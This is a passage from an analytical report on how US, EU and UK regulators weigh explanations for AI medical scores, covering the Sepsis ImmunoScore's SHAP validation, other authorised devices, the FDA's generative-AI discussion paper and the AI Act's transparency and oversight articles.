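The genetic variants example comes closest to a test of plausibility, because the FDA objects to an input whose relevance nobody has established. But the software only loses its exemption, and the manufacturer can still apply for authorisation and try to show that the variants improve the prediction.

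These rules may also affect how developers combine data types. The FDA generally treats the results of an authorised device as medical information when doctors use the device as labelled, and gives the summarised output of image-analysis software as an example. A company could therefore get an ECG score authorised, then offer a separate program that combines the reported score with the patient's age and blood tests. That program could be exempt if it met the other conditions, whereas a single model that took in both the raw tracing and the blood tests would be a device. This gives companies a reason to prefer late fusion, although it was the weaker design in the SleepFM-2 comparison.

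### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images. The paper states that it is neither draft guidance nor a proposed change of policy. According to MedTech Dive, no device now on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The paper is relevant to learned biomarkers because a manufacturer might add a language model that explains a score to the doctor.

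*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in the paper, covering risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring afterwards, the large models that companies build devices on, and AI agents that carry out several steps on their own. The FDA's main idea for evaluation resembles how doctors qualify. *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (DHInsights, 2026) lists five areas that an initial test would cover: clinical knowledge, analytic capabilities, safety behaviours, communication and generalisability. Manufacturers would then confirm the results on clinical cases, for instance by running the device in a working clinic without letting it affect care. The FDA might judge performance against a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician.

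None of these areas requires an account of how the model reaches its answers. Testing communication could even favour plausible explanations over faithful ones. For example, a language model might attribute a higher score to a patient's broad QRS complex, and examiners might find this clear and medically sound even though the patient's heart rhythm had raised the score. To detect this, testers would have to alter the QRS complex and the rhythm separately and check whether the score changes as the explanation implies.

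The paper discusses explanation mainly in relation to who will use the device. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether users have enough clinical knowledge to evaluate an output independently. This resembles the review condition for decision-support software. Patients may be less able than professionals to judge whether an answer is reliable, and the FDA also raises questions about generalists who use a tool in place of specialists. An explanation that lets a cardiologist check a score might therefore falsely reassure a patient.

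The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the agency's earlier guidance allowed for this trade, but the agency has been reluctant to make it. The trade is also difficult for an unexplained diagnostic score, because monitoring can reveal missed cases only if the hospital keeps testing some patients whose scores are negative. For weak pumping, that means many extra ultrasound scans.

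Another proposal would give regulators more information than clinicians by letting companies that build large general-purpose models voluntarily file confidential details with the FDA. Device manufacturers could then refer to these files in their own applications. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that manufacturers would still have to evaluate the finished device. It also warns that formal policy could take months or years, since the main guidance on AI devices came several years after a similar discussion paper in 2019. But drafting advice on generative AI is among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

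### Biomarkers for drug trials

The FDA asks for more biological explanation when a biomarker is meant for drug development, where companies use biomarkers to select patients for trials or to measure whether a treatment is working. The FDA can qualify a biomarker for a stated purpose, called its context of use, and any company may then use it for that purpose without justifying it again. The developer submits a biological rationale and evidence that the measurement is reliable and relates to the outcome. The standard for the rationale is fairly modest, similar to the one in the FDA-NIH glossary.

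AIM-MASH, made by the US company PathAI, shows how an AI tool can meet this standard. It grades scanned liver biopsies from patients with MASH, a disease in which fat and inflammation damage the liver. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a positive qualification opinion in March 2025, and the FDA qualified the tool in December 2025. Both agencies called it AIM-NASH, after the disease's former name. PathAI trained it on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. A pathologist still checks each result. The EMA's committee accepted that one pathologist using the tool gives less variable readings than the usual consensus of three.

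The biological rationale was fairly easy to supply because AIM-MASH grades features pathologists already use: fat, inflammation, swollen liver cells and scarring. Doctors know how these relate to the disease, and neither agency needed PathAI to explain how the network recognises a swollen cell. In this respect the tool resembles a concept bottleneck model. The developer of a score that predicted liver failure directly from the slide would have no such features to cite and would have to find another rationale.

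The FDA has good reason to ask for more biology in drug trials. If a trial measures a drug's success by a change in a biomarker, researchers have to assume that the change reflects a real benefit. In CAST that assumption was wrong, and patients died. The doctors already had a convincing biological rationale, so a rationale alone would not have helped, which is why the FDA also wants clinical data. Using an ECG score to choose patients for an ultrasound scan requires no such assumption. But this difference depends on how people use a score, and the legal categories do not always reflect that use. The Hypotension Prediction Index is a device, yet its use depends on the kind of causal claim that a drug company would have to support with a trial.

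## How did the FDA weigh explanation when it authorised particular biomarkers?

On 2 April 2024 the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a test from the Chicago company Prenosis. According to MedTech Dive, it was the first FDA-authorised AI tool for predicting and diagnosing sepsis, although hospitals already used others that the FDA had not reviewed. The ImmunoScore is a learned multimodal biomarker, and its result screen gives doctors a SHAP explanation for each patient. The FDA's published summary of its decision shows what Prenosis had to prove about the score and what it tested about the explanation.

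### The evidence for the Sepsis ImmunoScore

A doctor orders the ImmunoScore for an adult with suspected sepsis, at the same time as a blood culture. The result is a number from 0 to 100 that indicates the risk that the patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. The FDA's summary, reproduced online by the medical-device software firm Innolitics, lists 22 inputs: age, six vital signs, four blood counts, eight routine chemistry results, lactate, and two proteins that rise with infection or inflammation (procalcitonin and C-reactive protein).

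Prenosis accepted an input if published research had already linked it to sepsis, if the Sepsis-3 definition used it, or if its correlation with patients getting worse was well established. This is the only biological rationale in the summary, and it justifies each input separately without explaining what the combined score measures. Under the third criterion, an input could qualify through correlation alone.

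The model is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, whose estimates it averages. Each tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether systolic pressure is below a certain value. Prenosis grew each tree from a different random sample of its 2,366 training patients. A doctor could read any single tree, but nobody can follow all 1,000 at once. Twelve of the 22 inputs are required, and if any of the other ten are missing, the software estimates them from the inputs it has.

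Prenosis tested the score on 746 patients at three hospitals. Three doctors reviewed each patient's record, without seeing the score, and decided whether the patient had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.81 when measured against the majority's judgement and 0.84 among only the patients on whom all three agreed. The second figure is probably higher because patients on whom doctors disagree are also harder for a model to classify. Prenosis had set a goal of 0.75 in advance.

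Only one of these hospitals, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, was fully independent of the training and tuning sites, although the FDA's summary describes all three that way. The other two supplied about half of the 746 validation patients and also 180 of the 366 tuning patients, on whom Prenosis checked whether the model needed more training.

Prenosis fixed the boundaries between the four risk categories before the validation study. It accepted a false-positive rate of 50% at the lowest boundary because about half of patients without sepsis were already receiving antibiotics within three hours of a blood culture. The published results by category cover 698 patients.

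| Risk category (score) | Patients | Sepsis within 24 hours | Sepsis that began after the result | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 12.2) | 232 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Medium (12.2 to 30.6) | 157 | 12.7% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| High (30.6 to 87.2) | 276 | 36.6% | 14.2% | 8.7% |
| Very high (87.2 or more) | 33 | 69.7% | 50.0% | 18.2% |

The risk of sepsis rises steeply from one category to the next, but in 99 of the 151 patients with sepsis, the condition had begun before the result arrived, so the test did not predict it. The fourth column leaves those patients out, and the rates fall by more than half in the medium and high categories. The very high category then contains only 20 patients, so its 50% rate is a rough estimate.

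The inputs also overlap with the definition of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis when an infection raises their SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, by at least two points. The inputs to both SOFA and the ImmunoScore include platelets, bilirubin, creatinine and blood pressure, so the reviewing doctors relied partly on the same numbers as the model. This is acceptable in a diagnostic aid, but it makes the AUROC weaker evidence that the score detects something doctors would otherwise miss. A comparison with SOFA alone or procalcitonin alone would have helped, but the summary contains neither.

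Seven patients with sepsis fell into the low category, and the FDA was concerned that a low score could delay treatment. Their outcomes reassured it somewhat, because none of the seven died and only one needed intensive care within a day, whereas 12.8% of all the patients with sepsis died. But this is weak evidence, since seven people who each had a 12.8% risk of death would all survive about 38% of the time.

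Prenosis also simulated 1,000 sets of measurement errors for each patient, and the AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. Individual scores were less steady, typically varying with a standard deviation of about 6 points near the boundary between medium and high, so a patient with a score of 28 could easily be placed in the high category if the same tests were repeated. In another simulation, Prenosis deleted all ten optional inputs from 305 complete records. This changed the risk category of 83 patients, lowering it for 76 of them. A hospital that skips the optional tests will therefore tend to underestimate the risk.

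### What doctors see on the screen

The FDA's summary includes a sample result screen with a score of 92, in the very high category. The inputs listed as increasing the risk are a breathing rate of 63 a minute, a systolic pressure of 77 mmHg, a temperature of 39.9°C and raised procalcitonin, C-reactive protein, sodium and chloride. The inputs listed as decreasing it are platelets, creatinine, the patient's age of 56 and a white cell count of 11.5 billion per litre. A separate list shows that albumin was unavailable, so the missing result does not appear as a reason for the score.

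The screen marks the white cell count as abnormal, and a high count is a well-known sign of infection, yet it appears as evidence against sepsis. The comparison group may explain this, because the SHAP baseline is the average for the training patients, all of whom had suspected sepsis. If their average white cell count was 13, for example, 11.5 would be fairly reassuring, even though it is high for a healthy person.

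The FDA gives two warnings about such cases. The first is that the relationship between the inputs and the estimate "may be complex", and that an abnormal value may contribute little because other inputs contribute more. This explains a small contribution but not one in the unexpected direction. The second, broader warning is that the SHAP values explain only how the algorithm calculated this patient's score, and do not indicate the "clinical or biological significance" of a measurement or how much weight a clinician should give it. In effect, the FDA authorised the display as a feature attribution and ruled out reading it as a physiological explanation.

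Prenosis also ranked all 22 inputs by their total SHAP credit across the validation patients. Procalcitonin came first, followed by breathing rate, platelets and systolic pressure. White cell count came last, with about 1% of the total. Six measurements related to organ failure (platelets, the two blood pressures, bilirubin, creatinine and blood oxygen) accounted for about 40% of the credit. Six markers of infection or inflammation accounted for about 20%, more than half of it from procalcitonin.

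The ranking may mean that the score tracks failing organs more than infection. That would make sense in patients whose doctors already suspect an infection, because signs of infection do little to tell these patients apart. But the ranking is weak evidence for this. Neutrophils make up most white cells, so the two counts overlap heavily, and SHAP can split the importance between them in more than one way. Prenosis did not test the idea against anything outside the model, for instance by comparing scores in patients with organ failure from infection and from other causes.

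Prenosis did test whether the SHAP values were stable. For each patient, it created 200 copies of the record with random errors in the inputs, within the limits that US laboratory rules or published research allow, and recalculated the SHAP values each time. It summarised the results with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance from the added errors)

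If an input's SHAP value has a standard deviation of 3 points between patients and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the ICC is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90. At an ICC of 0.50, the errors change the value as much as real differences between patients do.

The lower end of each 95% confidence interval had to exceed 0.90 for the ten most important inputs and 0.75 for the rest, and no input could fall below 0.50. All ten met their threshold, as did 11 of the other 12. Temperature missed its threshold but stayed above 0.50. The FDA attributes this in its summary to the large errors in the simulation, which allowed thermometer readings to be wrong by up to 1°C, enough to turn a normal temperature into a fever. That is a fair reason, but thermometers in busy emergency departments do make errors, so the contribution shown for a fever is among the least dependable items on the screen.

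The FDA concluded that the SHAP values were "adequately reproducible and correct". The test is better evidence that they were reproducible than that they were correct, because a method that assigned credit wrongly but consistently would also pass. A removal test like Jaheen's on mammograms would have checked faithfulness, but the summary does not report one. The software also estimates SHAP values from only 100 random samples. It uses a fixed seed to draw the same samples every time, so repeat results agree and do not reveal the error from using so few samples.

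In the last test, 30 users (15 nurses, five physicians, five physician assistants and five nurse practitioners) had a training session and, at least a day later, answered questions about an image of the result screen over a video call. They could consult the manual. The questions covered when the score was generated, what it meant and what to do if there was no result. They also covered whether the users understood the SHAP values and found them useful, although neither counted as a critical task. Every participant scored above the pass mark of 90%.

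*Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) describes the same numbers of nurses and other clinicians, with eight assessments per person. It specifies that the SHAP values are "interventional", another name for marginal sampling, which fits the FDA's warning against reading them as biology.

None of the listed tasks required clinicians to recognise a wrong score, so the test could not have detected the over-reliance that appeared in the experiments on melanoma and respiratory failure.

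### What the special controls require

The ImmunoScore took the De Novo route, and in its classification order the FDA (2024) sets seven special controls for this type of device.

The most detailed control requires the manufacturer to test the device clinically on representative patients whose data were not used for training. The manufacturer must justify its performance goals and its method of deciding who had sepsis, and report results by hospital, demographic group and equipment. A second control requires laboratory-style tests of how measurement errors and missing inputs affect the output, and proof that any risk score is monotonic, meaning that a higher score goes with a higher risk.

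The remaining controls cover software checks, a human-factors test with the intended users, information on the screen, labelling, and monitoring after sale. The device must display its output with the information needed to interpret it, including a description of the inputs, the training data and the validation results. The label must state that doctors should not base a decision on the output alone. It must also describe situations in which the device may perform worse.

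None of the seven controls requires a physiological mechanism or a list of reasons for the score, such as SHAP values. A competitor could meet the control on interpretation by stating plainly what the score means and how well it performed. The FDA names overreliance as a risk of this type of device, but its remedies are the human-factors test, the label and the information on the screen.

Monotonicity is the closest thing to a rule about the score's behaviour, and it is fairly weak. Prenosis split the scores into eight bands and tested for an upward trend. The trend was clear overall, but the observed risk barely rose from 41% for scores of 50 to 67 to 42% for scores of 67 to 87. The rule also covers only the output, so a device could satisfy it even if a rising white cell count lowered the score, as long as patients with higher scores had sepsis more often.

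### The second sepsis device

Two years later, on 30 April 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared a sepsis device from Bayesian Health of New York through the 510(k) route, with the ImmunoScore as its predicate. The two devices share an intended use but work differently. Bayesian Health's software monitors every adult from arrival at the emergency department onwards, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and raises a "Sepsis Risk High" flag. It uses 115 inputs, including medical history, procedures, medications and requests for specialist consultations, while the ImmunoScore uses 22.

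Some of these inputs could record a clinician's suspicion, as antibiotic orders did in Epic's first sepsis score. The public summary does not list the medications, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include antibiotics. Bayesian Health's method of counting successes does not settle the question either, because a flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis. The summary does not report how many flags came before the doctors' first orders for suspected sepsis.

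Bayesian Health tested the device on 7,732 hospital encounters at four hospitals, of which 233 involved sepsis. The device flagged 185 of those (79.4%) and correctly raised no flag in 89.5% of the others. The company had specified in advance that the lower end of the confidence interval for each percentage should exceed 80%. The first missed this target, with an interval of 74.2% to 84.6%. The FDA acknowledged the miss and cleared the device on the "totality" of its performance, including the finding that 11.7% of individual flags were correct.

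That looks much worse than the ImmunoScore, where about 40% of patients in the high and very high categories had sepsis. Prevalence explains much of the gap, because sepsis occurred in about 3% of Bayesian Health's encounters and 22% of the ImmunoScore patients. At its boundary between medium and high, the ImmunoScore had a sensitivity of about 82% and a specificity of about 66%. With the same sensitivity and specificity at a prevalence of 3%, only about 7% of its positive results would be correct, compared with 19% for Bayesian Health, counting each encounter once. The ImmunoScore might do better than 7% among patients not suspected of having sepsis, because fewer of them are seriously ill, but the FDA's judgement that the devices were equivalent seems defensible.

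The standard for explanation was looser for Bayesian Health's software, which shows a summary of clinical factors "potentially contributing" to a flag. The public document does not explain how these factors are selected or report any test of their stability. It says a human-factors test found the device safe and effective for its users, but not how many people took part or what they had to do. The FDA's special controls do not require more on the explanation, so the detailed SHAP tests in the first decision were not required for the second.

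### The hypotension index and the prostate test

The FDA took a similar approach before the ImmunoScore, when it granted the De Novo request for the Hypotension Prediction Index in March 2018 (summarised in Innolitics' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) Feature Software*). Under the approved indication, the index offers "physiological insight" into a patient's likelihood of low blood pressure. The main evidence came from the records of two groups of 52 and 204 surgical patients, in whom the index had AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.88 for events within 15 minutes. It raised 23 false alarms in 4,252 non-events.

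That near-perfect specificity was a sign of selection bias in how researchers had chosen the non-events. The summary doesn't describe the rule for choosing them, although one special control requires manufacturers to describe and justify any selection criteria. Edwards Lifesciences may have done so in documents that the FDA did not publish. The bias also affected the label, which states that hypotension followed 92.9% of readings between 85 and 89, whereas fewer than a third of the index's alarms were correct in Mulder and colleagues' surgical patients.

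The FDA also received an experiment that came closer to testing physiology than anything in the sepsis decisions. Edwards lowered the blood pressure of five pigs in two ways, by bleeding them and by giving them a drug that widens the blood vessels, and recorded the index. Both are known causes of hypotension, so the experiment could in principle show that the index responds to each. But because both lower blood pressure, a plain pressure alarm would have responded too.

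Another special control for the index requires a "scientific justification" of the algorithm's validity. The FDA specifies only that this must include a check of the calculations and validation on an independent dataset, not an explanation of mechanism. The index does not show why it rose. In the usability test, Edwards checked whether 15 clinicians understood that they should consult the related measurements on the monitor before acting, but not whether those measurements led them to the right cause.

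The FDA will authorise a score with no explanation, as it did with ArteraAI Prostate. In its order of 31 July 2025, the FDA (2025) created a new device type for software that estimates cancer prognosis from digital images. The test estimates a man's ten-year risk that his prostate cancer will spread or kill him. It uses only scanned slides of biopsy tissue, according to the summary reproduced by Innolitics, so it is not multimodal. Doctors can enter clinical data, but the software only prints them in the report. A network learned the features from the slides, and no pathologist named or selected them.

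In 886 patients at three US sites, the cancer had spread within ten years in 28.1% of the high-risk group and 3.3% of the low-risk group, compared with 8.1% overall. The patient report contains risk categories and, for some men, a percentage. The FDA lists no heat map or other explanation of which tissue features raised the risk. The FDA's special controls require descriptions of the data, precision studies, clinical validation and statements of the device's limits. Unlike the controls for the hypotension index and the ImmunoScore, they do not require a human-factors test.

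The results for African American patients show why the missing explanation matters. Of those in the low-risk category, 9.0% had cancer that spread within ten years, compared with 2.9% of other low-risk patients. African American men with a "low" result therefore had a slightly higher risk than the average for the whole study. There were only 72 African American patients, so this may be chance, and the FDA advises doctors to take the small number into account. If researchers knew which tissue features the score uses, they could check whether those features mean the same thing in both groups. Without that knowledge, only a larger study can show whether the difference is real.

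The FDA also approved a change control plan that lets Artera add slide scanners without a new submission for each one. A pathology network can learn features specific to a scanner, so the plan's value depends on how well Artera's tests of each new scanner would detect a shift in the scores.

| Device | Inputs | Main evidence | Explanation shown | Published test of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
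| Hypotension Prediction Index (2018) | Arterial pressure waveform | 52 and 204 surgical patients, AUROC 0.95 and 0.88; five pigs | Related measurements, but not the reasons for the index | 15 clinicians' understanding that they should check other measurements |
| Sepsis ImmunoScore (2024) | 22 items: age, vital signs, blood tests | 746 patients, AUROC 0.81 and 0.84 | SHAP values for each patient | Stability when inputs contain errors; 30 clinicians' understanding |
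| ArteraAI Prostate (2025) | Scanned biopsy slides | 886 patients, ten-year risk of spread 3.3% (low) to 28.1% (high) | None listed | Not applicable |
| Bayesian Health sepsis device (2026) | 115 items from patient records; full list not disclosed | 7,732 encounters, 79.4% of sepsis cases flagged | Summary of contributing factors; method not disclosed | Users tested; number of users and tasks not disclosed |

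### What the four decisions can support

The decisions fit the FDA's general guidance. In each case the agency relied mainly on evidence that the score predicts the outcome, and it limited the device to use alongside other clinical information. For ArteraAI, the FDA counted this limit as a protection because doctors were unlikely to base a decision on the result alone. Each of the ImmunoScore's 22 inputs had some link to sepsis in the literature, but the FDA also authorised ArteraAI, whose network used features with no such history. An ECG score for weak heart pumping could probably be authorised on similar terms if it performed well against ultrasound scans, even without an explanation of whether it tracks slow conduction or weak muscle.

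Where manufacturers offered explanations, the FDA treated them as part of the user interface. The published tests covered whether clinicians understood the display and, in one case, whether the values were stable. None checked whether an explanation was faithful to the model or helped users reject a wrong result.

Four authorisations are a small sample. The FDA does not normally publish the requests it declines, so nobody outside the agency can check whether a missing or implausible explanation has ever contributed to a refusal. The review times are hard to interpret because the devices differed in many ways besides explanation. ArteraAI, which had no explanation, took 248 days, compared with 333 for the ImmunoScore and 536 for the hypotension index.

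All three reviews took far longer than the 120 days the law allows for a De Novo decision, which suggests that reviewers and manufacturers exchanged many questions and answers that the public summaries leave out. An FDA reviewer may have asked Prenosis which process in the body its score follows, or Edwards how it had chosen its non-events, and may have accepted an answer that was never published. It is also unclear from the Prenosis summary whether the company proposed the test of the SHAP values or the FDA insisted on it.

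## What do European and British rules require?

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a diagnostic AI hires a notified body to review it before sale, rather than applying to a central agency like the FDA. A notified body is a certification organisation that a member state has designated to check medical devices. From August 2028, most diagnostic AI will also have to comply with the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for how well users can interpret and overrule a system. The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where the device regulator, the MHRA, has so far published only non-binding principles and workshop findings on explanation. A manufacturer can satisfy all of these rules without knowing which process in the body the AI's score tracks.

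### How a notified body certifies a score

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers most medical devices, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on samples such as blood. A learned multimodal biomarker may combine sample results with other data, and EU guidance puts such software under the IVDR only if the sample results substantially drive its purpose. An ECG score for weak heart pumping that also uses one blood test would probably fall under the MDR. The Sepsis ImmunoScore would probably fall under the IVDR, since 15 of its 22 inputs are blood results.

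The MDR sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Zhang, Li and colleagues explain in *A decade of review in global regulation and research* (2025) that the MDR's Rule 11 moved most AI software out of the lowest class. Software that informs a diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and Class III if a wrong decision could cause death. The ECG score would be Class IIa or IIb, depending on how much harm a missed case could do.

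Manufacturers certify most Class I devices themselves, but a notified body must assess devices in every higher class. The body audits the manufacturer's procedures for design, testing and monitoring, and reviews the technical documentation, including the clinical evidence. For Class IIa, it reviews the documentation of only a sample of the manufacturer's devices. European notified bodies have agreed on a standard questionnaire for AI devices. Once the body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can add the CE mark and sell the device throughout the EU. The EU has no counterpart to the FDA's 510(k) route, so each score needs its own clinical evaluation, although the manufacturer may draw on data from an equivalent device.

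### An association with a "physiological state"

The EU uses the same three-part scheme for clinical evidence as the FDA. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) adapts the scheme to EU law. It defines valid clinical association as the link between a software's output and "a clinical condition or physiological state". The group consists of representatives of all member states, and its guidance is not legally binding.

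Under this wording, the manufacturer has to name a physiological state and show that the score is associated with it, but does not have to explain the physiology that links them. A low ejection fraction is a physiological state, so comparing scores with ultrasound results could establish the association. Similarly, the IVDR's definition of clinical performance requires results to be "correlated with" a condition or a physiological process.

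The association also has to be well founded or clinically accepted. Under the guidance, this means that the broad medical community accepts it, peer-reviewed literature describes it, or both. Manufacturers can cite technical standards, professional guidelines, systematic reviews and clinical studies, and can produce new data to fill gaps. The group acknowledges that the association may be hard to establish and allows evidence of clinical performance to support it. For a newly trained score, one comparison with ultrasound could therefore support both requirements, as in the United States.

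The Medical Device Coordination Group adds that the association should show that "sound scientific principles" underpin the software's use. In one of its examples, the manufacturer of software that detects an irregular heartbeat from a digital stethoscope has to show that abnormal heart sounds are associated with irregular rhythms. Doctors can establish this link between the signal and the disease without any software. The developer of an ECG score could similarly cite evidence that people whose hearts pump weakly often have abnormal ECGs, but this would not show which abnormalities the network uses.

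Another example is an app that reads a test strip for calprotectin, a protein that rises in the stool when the bowel is inflamed. The strip's colour indicates the protein's concentration, and published studies link that concentration to the stage of disease. An assessor can check each step separately. A learned score usually has no intermediate steps to check, unless its developer built them in with a concept bottleneck.

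The group's third example is closer to a learned score. A sleep app uses a phone's movement sensor and microphone to predict whether a patient with sleep apnoea will benefit from CPAP, a machine that keeps the airway open with air pressure. The group says this link is not well established, and the remedy in its example is a retrospective study of existing patient data. This seems lenient, because elsewhere in the guidance the group says that software that predicts a patient's future state may need a prospective study. The example confirms that a manufacturer can make up for missing biological knowledge with evidence that the prediction works.

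The guidance also affects how developers combine data types. Manufacturers should consider validating clinical performance again with each new release, and may validate one module alone if it works independently of the others. In a late-fusion score, which combines the outputs of separate models, a developer who retrains the ECG model could perhaps limit much of the new testing to that model. In a model that encodes the ECG and blood results jointly, a change to either part can alter how the model treats the other, so the developer would have to test the whole score.

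### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They also include AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, if the product needs assessment by an outside body. Those laws include the MDR and the IVDR. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), this second group includes the vast majority of AI devices, leaving out only self-certified ones such as some in Class I. The ECG score would be high-risk in Class IIa or IIb.

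Article 13, on transparency, requires manufacturers to design a system so that deployers (organisations that use it, such as hospitals) can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Manufacturers also have to supply clear instructions covering the intended purpose, accuracy, known risks, the data and, where appropriate, performance in particular groups of patients. The instructions have to describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable". The manufacturer of a score with a SHAP display would therefore have to describe the display, while the manufacturer of a score without one would probably have nothing to describe.

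Article 13 therefore requires usable instructions but not an explanation of the mechanism. A notified body could read it more strictly and decide that doctors cannot interpret a score of 0.7 without knowing what raised it. The more natural reading is that doctors need to know what the score means, for instance that about 70 in 100 similar patients had weak pumping. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) similarly describes the article as requiring transparency and information for deployers.

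The requirement to describe the model is in Article 11 instead. The manufacturer's technical documentation must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices and the relevance of its parameters. Notified bodies and authorities receive this documentation, but doctors normally do not. Like the description the FDA requests, it covers the network's design, not what the network measures in the body.

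Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The staff responsible must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Interpretation tools such as heat maps are relevant, but the article does not require any particular one. The text leaves open whether manufacturers must show how often users reject wrong results, which the experiments on melanoma and respiratory failure measured. The article would be more demanding if notified bodies asked for this evidence.

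### A patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation, but it covers few diagnostic devices. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right arises when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The European Commission's *Article 86*, which incorporates the 2026 amendments, still limits the right to systems listed in Annex III.

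A device that is high-risk only because of the MDR or IVDR is therefore outside Article 86. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026) points out that some devices also belong in Annex III. The clearest case is emergency triage, which Annex III lists. If a hospital used a sepsis score sold for triage to decide who waited longest, a patient who came to harm could ask for an explanation. The hospital would have to tell the patient that the score placed them in a low-priority group and what else the nurse considered, but not which process in the body had kept the score low.

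EU data protection law may also give people a right to an explanation. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 matters only where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not already provide one. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to decisions that a machine makes alone, so they do not normally cover a diagnosis by a doctor who has read a score. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about credit scores, that a score can itself be such a decision if someone else relies on it heavily. The rules might therefore cover a hospital whose staff follow a score almost automatically. The distinction between automated and human decisions matters because, according to Blackman and Veerapen, many people who argue that medical AI must be explainable confuse unexplained AI with automated decision-making.

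### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the main duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products under Annex I, including medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the law's preamble, the changes were needed partly because of delays in technical standards and in setting up national assessment systems.

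The amendments do not specify which date applies to a device that falls under both annexes, such as a sepsis score for triage. They do require the manufacturer to follow the assessment procedure in device law. A cautious manufacturer would prepare for December 2027.

It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. A consumer manual from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025), written before the amendments, gave the date as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not change that date but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The right in Article 86 probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

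Medical devices remain in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I. Products in Section A have to meet the Act's requirements directly, in addition to their own safety laws. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and the EU is to write similar requirements into the laws for those products. Parliament proposed moving the MDR and IVDR to Section B, as the device industry wanted, but the final law moved only machinery.

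The Omnibus allows some relief from double regulation. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify which AI Act duties can be limited because product law already gives equal or better protection. These may include the duties in Articles 13 and 14. The MDR already requires instructions for use, so the Commission could decide that part of Article 13 is redundant for medical devices. No limit may reduce the overall level of protection. Parliament and the member states will have three months to object.

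The AI Act will apply to a high-risk system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches an ECG score in 2027 and leaves it unchanged may therefore never have to comply with Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged, and public hospitals may count as public authorities. Retraining a model on new data can change what its score tracks, but it is unclear whether this counts as a significant design change.

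| Provision | What it requires | Mechanism required? | Covers a diagnostic device in Class IIa or above? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device law and guidance | Evidence that the score relates to a condition or physiological state | No | Yes | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 11 | Description of the model, for assessors | No | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Interpretable output and usable instructions, for hospitals | No | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
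| AI Act, Article 14 | Design that lets staff understand, override and stop the system | No | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of the AI's role in a decision, for the affected person | No | Only if Annex III also lists the use | Probably December 2027 in practice |

Other changes may come before 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the MDR and IVDR. According to Taylor Wessing, the AI Act would then apply to medical devices only to a limited extent. If Parliament and the member states adopt the proposal, notified bodies would check AI requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment, and Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, in their present form, might never apply to diagnostic scores.

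### The MHRA's workshop on explanations

On 18 March 2025, the MHRA held a virtual workshop on explaining medical AI with people from industry, clinical practice, regulation and research. It was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA and companies examine real products to find regulatory problems early. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports the findings, which it states are not formal MHRA policy.

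The participants agreed that explanations should differ by audience. Developers need to find and fix faults, regulators need proof that a system is safe, clinicians need to judge whether a suggestion fits medical practice, and patients need a plain account of how a decision about them was made. They thought too much detail could reduce confidence and too little could lead to blind trust. They recommended that the MHRA consider separate criteria for each group, and favoured displays that give a summary first and more detail on request.

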